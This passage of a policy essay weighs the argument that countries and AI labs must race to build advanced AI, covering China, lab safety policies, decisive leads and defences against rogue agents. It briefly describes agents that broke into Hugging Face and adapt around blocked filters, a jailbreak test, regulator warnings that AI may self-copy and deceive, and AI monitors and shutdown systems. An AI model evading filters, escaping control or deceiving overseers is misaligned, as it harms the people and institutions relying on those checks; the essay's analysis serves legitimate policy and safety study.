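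Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument more bluntly in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published the same year. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy so that America would win. He also thought a large lead would improve safety, because the leading country could use some of that time to work on alignment. On premise 1, that rivals will have such AI, he was forecasting a Chinese effort rather than reporting an existing one.

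In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI used the China argument to support its policy requests. It contrasted democratic AI with authoritarian AI and asked for federal relief from state AI laws. It also asked that American companies be free to train models on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would do so anyway. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

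The copyright request goes further than the threat from China justifies. More books and newspapers may well make a better model. But even if national security requires that American companies have this material, it does not follow that they should get it without paying, since a company or the government could buy licences.

Anthropic makes a more careful case in a May 2026 paper. It argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. A regime could also deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". If a Chinese lab had been first to build a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the company says, the Chinese government would have had first access to a tool for breaking into critical American infrastructure.

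*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects to an earlier version of this reasoning, arguing that how a government treats its own citizens does not show that it threatens anyone else. Amodei worried about China partly because it was an autocracy with a surveillance state, yet he conceded that the Chinese people themselves were the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. The objection is a good one against that inference, but it is weaker against the May paper, in which Anthropic also accuses China of hacking governments and companies across the world and of exporting surveillance technology to other autocrats. Those are harms to outsiders, though neither shows that China would use a lead in AI to dominate other nuclear powers.

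Anthropic says the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it expects an ongoing contest instead. It also warns that a close contest would itself be dangerous, because companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. To widen America's lead over China, it wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It adds that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead.

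This makes sense if China is the main source of the pressure. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, suggests that it may not be. According to a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the companies actually racing to AGI are mostly based in the United States and are racing "against each other". A two-year lead over Chinese labs would not give Anthropic any lead over OpenAI or Google. It would give the American government more room to slow all of them down, but only if the government wanted to.

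Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. This evidence is independent of Anthropic, but the test measured whether a model helps people who want to do harm. It doesn't show whether a developer can keep control of its own systems or shut them down.

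### Zuckerberg's version

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a version of the argument in an essay on 10 August 2026, the day Meta released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. He wants everyone to have superintelligence. If a few people, companies, governments or "AI itself" control it, he argues, the outcome will be worse for everyone else. He says that most other labs build for large institutions and would shift the balance of power towards those institutions if the labs led. Like the argument about careful developers, this one holds that the world needs the right company to lead, but it values wide access to AI in place of caution.

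Mark Zuckerberg combines this argument with the one about China. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Chinese start-ups lead in open-weight models, and that Zuckerberg attributes their lead to extra American restrictions on training data. He wants those restrictions reduced. According to The Standard's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), he prefers close collaboration between the labs and the government to "a rigid process and review timeline", and warns that even a one-month delay could add "significant risk to American leadership".

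A month's delay seems unlikely to be decisive. Anthropic estimates that America is at least several months ahead in closed models, which their owners keep on their own servers. America is already behind in open models, so a month's delay there would widen an existing gap. An open model also cannot give one country exclusive use of a capability, because a Chinese company can download it on the day it comes out. Leading in open models could still bring customers, influence over standards and less dependence on Chinese software, which are worth having but do not amount to a decisive advantage.

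Zuckerberg and Anthropic both start from the claim that America must lead, but they also draw opposite conclusions about distillation. Anthropic wants the government to disrupt it because Chinese labs use it to catch up. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg defending the freedom to learn from anything one can observe, and saying that the United States "will not be able to lead if we restrict ourselves on this front". Each company recommends the policy that suits its own position. Anthropic sells access to some of the strongest models, which others want to copy, while Meta has struggled to keep up with the leading labs and could benefit from learning from their models.

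### Safety promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

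The reasoning depends on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more system adds. Suppose a competitor has released a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack. A criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so a strict filter at OpenAI protects fewer people than before but still inconveniences honest customers. The clause is reasonable for this kind of misuse.

The argument works much less well for loss of control. If a competitor runs an agent that nobody can stop, a second such agent at OpenAI would be no less dangerous than the first. It might even be more dangerous, because the two could interact. A competitor's carelessness excuses a company's own only when their systems are substitutes, and uncontrolled agents do not substitute for each other.

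The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor sets only a low floor. If several companies adopted such a clause, each could weaken its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the industry without breaking its own policy. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the same month, Anthropic refused to give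 up its limits on military use of Claude, so it had not simply abandoned every restraint that was expensive to keep.

OpenAI's clause lets it adjust the safeguards on a model if a competitor releases one unsafely, whereas Anthropic's change lets it keep building unless it has a "significant lead" over its competitors. Such a lead is harder to establish than an unsafe release, and Anthropic itself calls estimates of the gap with China "necessarily uncertain". Because several American companies are near the frontier, Anthropic would rarely have a significant lead over all of them, so it would rarely have to pause.

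According to an analysis from Fudan University, an Anthropic report argues that a lab that pauses while others continue falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. The report therefore made any pause conditional on leading labs in several countries stopping together, with verification. This argument is serious, and it follows from the case for founding the company, since a company that is no longer at the frontier cannot lead by example. But a promise to stop when everyone else does gives no company a reason to stop first, so if all the leading companies make it, each can continue and truthfully say that the condition has not yet been met.

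Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. This statement does not mention competitors and appears stronger than the policy, but it has no stated test or procedure.

### Who spreads the race story?

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*. The study traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to promote policies, from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's companion article in Transformer covers the period from China's 2017 AI plan to the second Trump administration, using newspaper ads, industry papers and testimony to Congress.

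In 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Zuckerberg made an early version of the argument to the Senate, warning that restrictions on American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors cited the race with China to argue for more military spending on AI. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company, Scale AI, received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The chief executive of the data company Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would, and the company won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period.

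The study's most useful finding is that people have used the same story to support both stricter and looser rules, so the story itself gives little reason to prefer either. Under President Biden, officials and advisers who expected AGI soon used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under President Trump, it was used to support a sharp turn towards deregulation. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

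This kind of history shows who used the story and what they asked for. It cannot show what Congress would have done without the lobbying or what motivated the advocates. Liu accepts that some of them are sincere. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds the centre where she works. The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic and funded two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. These ties do not obviously bias the article in the foundation's favour, since Liu criticises policies that its grantees helped to design.

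Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Many repetitions of the story may therefore trace back to a few sources, and a reader should not count each as separate evidence. The story could still be true, because an American company could be first to notice a real Chinese programme.

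Politicians also make the argument themselves. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the understandings in the testimony, meaning the belief that American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. At the May 2025 hearing where Altman testified, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also wanted to beat China. Senators have their own reasons to talk this way, so lobbying is at most part of the explanation.

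### How much does self-interest matter?

The companies benefit from the argument. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals in the name of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government patronage. Aschenbrenner's warnings were also an investment thesis. Soon after publishing his essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Quartz describes Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement" for a company that wants to look like the only one expressing its worries publicly.

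Having a financial interest in the argument doesn't make these speakers wrong. Aschenbrenner may have bought shares in chip companies because he believed what he wrote, and people who build frontier models know things about them that outsiders do not. But a speaker's interest is a reason to give less weight to claims they make without evidence, and to look for signs that they would say the same thing if it were against their interests.

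Altman does poorly on that test. He told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls a minor safety provision. He may have had good objections to that provision, but the change suited his company. Zuckerberg has been more consistent. He warned about Chinese competition in both 2018 and 2026, each time while arguing against restrictions on Meta's business.

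Anthropic's record is more mixed. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that it was the only frontier developer to refuse service to majority-Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, a policy that loses it customers. He also recommended chip controls, but these do Anthropic little harm and hold back its Chinese competitors, so its support for them is weaker evidence of its sincerity. Chhabra had been a technology adviser in the Biden White House, and he told the senators that the administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough on AI. His criticism of a government he served in suggests that he holds this view for reasons other than his current salary. People outside Anthropic can separately check whether chips matter as much as he says.

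## Are rivals building superintelligence, and would a lead be decisive?

Some large Chinese companies now say openly that they want to build superintelligence. Whether the Chinese government wants it is much less clear. This matters for premise 1 (rivals will have such AI) because most advocates have a state in mind as the rival. In this version of the argument, premise 2 (a rival's having such AI would do grave harm) rests mainly on the claim that the AI would give the rival a decisive advantage. That depends on how far ahead a country could get and what it could do with the lead.

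### What Chinese companies are trying to build

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, has an unusually explicit plan to pursue artificial superintelligence. On 22 September 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the Qwen team would train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters as part of that pursuit, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and a rough measure of its size. Alibaba's current flagship has 2.4 trillion. The company also presented a new AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, which it plans to mass-produce from early 2027, and it wants more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032.

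Alibaba is also trying to make its models improve themselves. In a press release, Alibaba (2026) describes a month of "fully automated" runs in which Qwen3.8-Max designed experiments, checked data and diagnosed errors over 33 cycles. The model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests of ability, rose from 40 to 45. In the Khaleej Times report, Wu describes such work as needing limited rather than no human involvement. Both accounts come from Alibaba, which sells cloud services and whose shares rose 5 per cent that day.

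Z.ai, the start-up whose model helped Hugging Face, has similar plans. According to Mint, co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. If Z.ai spends that money, it will be hard to call the company indifferent to safety.

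These plans show what the companies want, and they make some commentary out of date. A day after Alibaba's announcement, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, wrote that self-improving AI did not yet appear imminent in China. He may still be right that a runaway process isn't imminent, since a gain of five points over 33 cycles is not explosive growth. But Chinese companies are now deliberately working on self-improving AI.

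The best evidence that the Chinese government is pushing companies concerns only the ability to find security flaws. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds them by itself, Beijing was alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. Z.ai said in August that it had matched Mythos. The episode shows that the government can direct companies towards a goal, but Beijing was responding to a specific American tool that could break into Chinese networks, so it doesn't show that the goal is superintelligence.

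### What the Chinese government wants

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article that many Western outlets covered as a statement about the AI race. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* translates the same word as "battleground", and Mint describes AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Some of the martial tone in English therefore comes from the translators. Chen did not name any country, as TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* points out, but he clearly meant the United States, because he named Claude Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model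 as threats to Chinese infrastructure.

Chen treats AI as a matter of great-power competition. He calls for China to mobilise national resources, become self-reliant in core technologies such as chips, and take an "application-oriented approach". He does not mention existential risk or slowing down. The dangers he lists are mostly political rumours, espionage, data leaks and attacks on infrastructure, and Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that he sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control and foreign threats. A country can compete in all these areas without trying to build superintelligence.

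Xi Jinping's July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai gives a similar picture. Xi said AI should be a trusted tool and "always under human control", and he spoke at length about industry and international cooperation. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took Xi's attendance as a sign that Beijing was raising AI from a technology priority to a pillar of geopolitical strategy. That could be true even if the strategy is mostly about factories and exports. A speech to foreign delegations is weak evidence of what a leader tells his own officials.

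A more useful source is an essay for a domestic audience, *Accurately Grasping the Frontiers and Competitive Landscape of AI*, published in the Communist Party journal Qiushi in May 2026. Its author, Yu Xiaohui, heads a state research institute for information technology and was writing about what the leadership had asked for. He places the commanding heights that the Party wants to seize in industrial applications of AI. Yu also says that AI is moving towards "self-evolution" and that Chinese companies can leapfrog their rivals, so he has some interest in the frontier, but he presents it as a way to transform the economy.

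The main policy, "AI Plus", fits this description. Cowhig lists its six areas as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation, and stresses that it is neither a single funding programme nor a technology project. It therefore looks little like the Manhattan Project-style programme that the US commission recommended in 2024, though its science strand includes automated research and development, the part closest to self-improving AI.

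China reports fast progress on these terms. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) quotes officials as saying that daily use of AI, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process), grew more than 1,000-fold in two years. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) cites an AI adoption rate above 80 per cent in major industries, but does not define adoption, so the figure might include a steelworks that uses only one chatbot.

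### Choice or lack of chips?

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was running several AI races at once, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. He attributed this to Beijing's priorities and to China's limited access to computing power and capital. If China concentrates on cheap, useful models mainly because it lacks chips, it may turn to superintelligence once it has more of them. If it does so mainly because of Beijing's priorities, extra chips would mostly go to running more of the same models.

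There is evidence both that China's restraint in pursuing superintelligence is a choice and that it results from a shortage of computing power. An essay in American Affairs suggests that Beijing may sincerely measure success by how widely AI spreads, rather than having settled for second best. But *China's AI takes off* (2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, identifies advanced chips and the tools to make them as lasting constraints, and Wu said that supply problems limit how fast Alibaba's cloud business can grow. The Chinese companies with the most computing power also talk the most about superintelligence, which suggests that some of the restraint would fade if the shortage eased.

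China's government has warned about losing control of AI, but its warnings don't establish whether it is trying to build superintelligence. In 2025 its cyberspace regulator wrote that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humanity for control. The regulator's 2026 update added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. A government that believes this has a strong reason not to race. But American AI companies issue similar warnings and keep building, and China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". Some engineers at Chinese labs told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because their models were still behind.

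In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way. They pointed to low government investment in frontier systems, researchers who still moved between labs and countries, and the many frontier models that anyone could download. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported claims of a Chinese AGI race. Chen's article and the companies' plans have since weakened the point about rhetoric. The point about open models has held up better, because a government that expected AI to let one country dominate the rest would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models, and Chinese developers still compete largely through cheap, open ones.

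### How large is the gap?

People often express the gap between American and Chinese AI in months, but the available estimates measure different things. For instance, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports a comparison of computing power by Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team.

| What someone compared | Estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
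| General ability of the best models | 2 to 3 months (The Cipher Brief, April 2026); "months or more" (Chinese researchers in Mint, September 2026) | Models that labs use internally and have not released |
| Time to match one capability, finding security flaws | About four months, from access to Mythos in April to Z.ai's claim in August (Mint) | Everything else the models do; Z.ai made the claim itself |
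| Time to catch up on key technologies | One or two model generations (Yu) | Whether the company could have got there first |
| Computing power of the leading labs | 10 to 100 times more in the United States (eWeek) | How efficiently each side uses it |

None of the time estimates is very reliable. The Cipher Brief's figure comes from an opinion piece that gives no source for it. Yu says that top models now appear weeks apart rather than months, so a gap of one or two generations could be quite short, but he runs a state institute and was writing in a Party journal. A Chinese lab can also make the gap look smaller through distillation, which may let it reproduce an American model's answers without learning how to build the next model.

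If American labs have at least ten times as much computing power, it is unclear why they are only a few months ahead. One explanation is that catching up takes far less computation than leading, because the follower already knows what works. Another is that the American advantage does not yet fully show in released models. Lin said that OpenAI and others were putting massive resources into next-generation research, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year. If that research succeeds, the gap in ability could widen.

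The answer also depends on the kind of AI. The United States leads in agentic models and the software around them, while China leads in AI for physical machines, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). The American lead is the relevant one for a race to superintelligence, though the Chinese lead might be for drones.

### What could China do within a year?

A government can change its policy on superintelligence much faster than it can build a chip industry. American planners therefore have reason to consider what China could do if its aims changed, not just what it aims to do now.

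If China's leaders decided this month to build superintelligence before anyone else, they could order competing companies to pool their chips and researchers. China would have enough people and electricity, since it produces about half of the world's AI researchers and adds more generating capacity each year than all other countries combined, according to The Cipher Brief. Chips would be the bottleneck. Alibaba says its V900 chip can work in clusters of up to 500,000, but nobody has built one that large. Pooling might give the project several times the computing power of any Chinese lab today, but if Lin is right about the size of the American advantage, it would still be well behind.

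A Chinese project could therefore probably stay within months of the frontier for the next year. To overtake the United States, it would need a better method, a theft or an American delay. Premise 1 is fairly strong if it means China will have powerful AI soon after the United States does, and much weaker if it means China is about to have it first. The timing of a Chinese system would also depend partly on American progress, so any proposal for restraint has to consider whether slowing the leader would also slow its followers. Anyone who wants to justify hurrying has to show that arriving first matters even when the gap is a few months.

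### The case for a decisive lead

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter" (TechRadar).

The best reason to believe that a small lead could be decisive is that AI may come to improve itself. If two countries follow exactly the same path three months apart, and AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are only about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's systems eight times as capable. With a doubling every week, they would be more than 8,000 times as capable. Capability is not a single measurable quantity, but the example shows how a three-month lead that hardly matters today could produce an enormous gap in capability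 later, even if the lead never grew longer.

The leader might also gain time, as Brose expects, and use its better systems to design weapons, break into its rival's networks and plan operations, all before the rival had similar systems.

So far, countries that were behind in AI have caught up. According to The Cipher Brief, people once credited the United States with a lead of more than a year. If that was right and the gap has shrunk to a few months, the American lead was not self-sustaining. But AI did little of the research during most of that period, so this record is weaker evidence of what will happen once AI does most of the research.

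### Why a lead might not last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea that AI reaches some level at which its owner can dominate everyone else. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. If each step is small, the leader has to get many steps ahead and stay there to dominate.

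A lead could be difficult to keep. Extra computing power and data seem to bring smaller and smaller gains, so pushing the frontier forward costs more than following it, and a follower can also learn from the leader's models through distillation. Yu also describes diminishing returns and reports that the cost of running mainstream models fell by 99 per cent in three years. This helps fast followers, who can soon afford what only the leader could before. The argument is weaker for software, because progress may not slow in the same way if AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to train their successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody yet knows whether it will slow.

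A rival could also steal the lead. The two authors cite a framework that grades the security of AI companies from 1 to 5, where 5 means a company can keep out the most determined operations of a powerful state. They put the leading companies at about 2 or 3, and think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to 4 or 5. A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the result of years of work at once, but still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it. In a fast intelligence explosion, a stolen model might also be out of date within weeks, so one theft would not be enough.

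If theft failed, the rival might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as another reason to doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead. This is little comfort, because on this account it takes a war to stop the lead from becoming decisive. They also point out that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. Even perfectly obedient AI would not remove the danger of misuse, preventive war or a gradual handover of power to machines, so winning the race would be less valuable than its advocates suppose.

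### From better models to military power

A better AI model can help win a war only if it changes what armed forces can do. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and found it rather unlikely that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, in research cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. On this view, military strength still depends largely on having many important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, according to The Cipher Brief, so a contest over production might favour China despite its weaker models.

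The Cipher Brief also argues that armed forces need tested, well-integrated models more than they need the newest ones. In the United States, certifying a supplier and its model for military use can take more than a year. If the rival is three months behind, it will have a similar model long before the American military finishes approving the first one. Hegseth's January memorandum is meant to remove this delay.

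Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A country with a model like Mythos could use it for cyberattacks on the day training finished, which is why a lead of a few months already worries the Chinese government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars, states with strong cyber forces have carried out few cyberattacks with very large effects. But those attacks relied on human hackers, and AI may let a state attack more targets at once.

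Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to a decisive advantage. To impose its will on a nuclear power, a country would have to be confident of disabling almost every warhead before anyone could launch it. Stopping 95 per cent would not be enough if the rest could destroy several cities. The country could not rehearse such an attack, so its leaders would have to risk those cities on an AI system's prediction that the plan would work.

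AI might nevertheless weaken nuclear deterrence. It could help find missiles and submarines, and fast autonomous weapons might destroy command systems before people could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that even the impression that a rival can do this may be dangerous, because a country that fears losing its weapons has to take ambiguous warnings more seriously and may keep its forces on hair-trigger alert. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a decisive advantage. That would be a grave harm, as premise 2 requires, but building AI faster would add to it.

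### Does the doubt change what a country should do?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their doubts in a table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. On the view they oppose, a country gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does, so it does better by racing whatever its rival does. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage.

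This changes less than it seems to, because a country that took its rival's choice as fixed would still lose nothing by racing. If the rival races, racing gives the country 1 instead of 0. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both give it 3. The two authors therefore also need the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, which they argue for separately. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. Their numbers also leave out the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, which would make racing look worse.

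Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a short lag implies. Someone who wants to race can say that with China three months behind, the United States cannot risk losing even one of those months. An opponent can reply that if China is always three months behind, no American lead will last long enough to dominate anyone, so there is little to win. Both can accept the same estimate of the gap but disagree about how much AI will improve in three months, and whether an army could use the improvement before its rival had it too. If AI improves at about its present pace and weapons still take a year to field, the opponent of racing has the better argument. If AI research comes to double capability every few weeks and the results work as software alone, a three-month lead could be a very large advantage.

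## Does an autonomous threat need an autonomous defence?

Premise 3 is that only AI of the same kind can counter autonomous or superintelligent AI. If it is false, a country or company that lacks the best AI might still be able to protect itself by other means. The premise matters most in the rogue-agent version of the argument, because a nuclear arsenal may deter a rival government but is unlikely to deter a runaway program.

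### Why people might be too slow

The strongest argument for autonomous defence is speed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,000 actions over a weekend, roughly one every ten seconds. If the defenders had needed to respond to every action, and a person had spent one minute approving each response, the approvals alone would have taken nearly twelve days without a break.

An attacker using AI agents can also outnumber human defenders. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main thing keeping cyberattacks from having strategic effects, and that AI will relieve this shortage. Anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a skilled agent, while a defender who relies on staff has to hire and train them.

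Agents can also adapt. A simple security filter blocks patterns that somebody has seen before. An agent that gets blocked can read the error message and try another route, so a rule that works at first may be useless within hours.

Together these points raise a serious worry that a side that requires human approval for every action will lose to one that lets the same model act freely, because each approval takes time. People can avoid this delay without handing over control if they decide in advance what the software should do. A bank's security team could decide on Monday that any machine sending customer records to an unknown address loses its network connection immediately. If a machine does this on Saturday night, the software can cut the connection while everyone is asleep.

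### Can aligned AI copy what a rogue AI does?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) made the idea of in-kind defence more precise. He proposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy. The human strategy would capture a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources and power that can serve many different goals. The name comes from a game theory argument about symmetric games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

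Suppose unaligned AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's money and computing power, and people with aligned AI control the rest. The unaligned systems discover a very profitable way to build data centres. If aligned systems can do the same for their users, both sides grow at the same rate and the split stays at about 99 to 1. People would not have to prevent every unaligned AI from existing, or have better AI than the unaligned systems. Christiano explained in the comments that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument, so it isn't a finding about how AI will behave.

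The assumption can fail in several ways:

- **Alignment may be costly.** If aligned systems are weaker or slower than unaligned ones, they cannot copy everything in time.
- **Humans may not understand the strategy.** Wei Dai, who commented at length on the post, argued that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and one common mistake is failing to grasp a subtle plan.
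- **People may not compete.** Christiano himself worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".
- **The two sides may not be equally vulnerable.** An engineered disease kills people and leaves software unharmed, so being able to copy that attack would be no help.

Dai's objection is the most relevant to premise 3, because it concerns whether human control and competitiveness are compatible. Dai complained that the preferences such an AI would follow seemed narrow when Christiano was arguing for safety and broad when he was arguing for competitiveness. Christiano replied that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, and that a user need not understand each move as long as the AI gathers resources in a way that keeps the user in control. Dai still found this confusing, and they did not settle the matter. It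 is still a problem for anyone who wants a defender that is both obedient and as free to act as its opponent.

Even if the assumption holds, it does not establish premise 3. It implies that aligned AI could be enough to keep a share of influence, but leaves open whether something simpler would also be enough. Defence also often means preventing a particular harm, which keeping a share of influence may not do. If a rogue agent cuts off a hospital's electricity, an aligned agent's ability to do the same does not protect the patients.

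### Four different requirements

People who say that a threat calls for autonomous AI may be asking for any of four properties.

| Requirement | What the defence must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Respond before the harm is done | A circuit breaker |
| Automated | Carry out a set task with nobody involved at that moment | Overnight software updates |
| Autonomous | Choose its own steps towards a goal and take them without approval | An agent told to "keep the intruder out" |
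| Superintelligent | Far outperform people in nearly all cognitive work | None yet |

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A mousetrap is fast and automated but has no intelligence. A superintelligent adviser could take a week to answer each question and never act on anything outside its own computer.

Point-defence guns on warships are fast and automated, and Directive 3000.09 can exempt this kind of supervised defence from senior review. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has its own radar and can fire without anyone pulling the trigger once the crew has switched it to automatic. It could hit a friendly aircraft by mistake, but it cannot leave the ship, give itself a new task or stop the crew from switching it off.

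Automatic software patching works in a similar way. A phone downloads a security fix overnight, checks that it comes from the manufacturer and installs it. People decided what the fix should do, and the automation delivers it to millions of phones faster than their owners would. This can still go badly wrong, as it did in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. But the faulty file did nothing to prevent its removal, and technicians could delete it.

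AI companies are now building automated defences against their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its response system after the Hugging Face attack and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In this system, one AI monitors the reasoning of other AIs. A monitor that can only stop a process is closer to a circuit breaker than to an agent with a mission, even if it is called autonomous. Its main limitation is that OpenAI cannot shut down servers that belong to someone else.

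### Intelligence without agency

Some attacks would be too complicated for fixed rules to detect. A defender might need to work out that twenty harmless-looking commands add up to a theft. Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025, is meant to supply this kind of understanding without pursuing any goals.

The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The answers are probabilities, and both parts track their own uncertainty. Developers train current chatbots largely to imitate and please people, which can teach the chatbots to deceive. Bengio and colleagues would train the Scientist AI only to explain and predict.

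An operator could use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they are carried out. The agent would propose an action, such as running a command on a hospital's server. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various harms, and the system would block the action if that probability was above a limit that people had set. The guardrail could be fast and automated because nobody would have to approve each command, and it could eventually become superintelligent while remaining non-agentic. The Scientist AI could also help human scientists design better defences by proposing hypotheses and experiments to test them.

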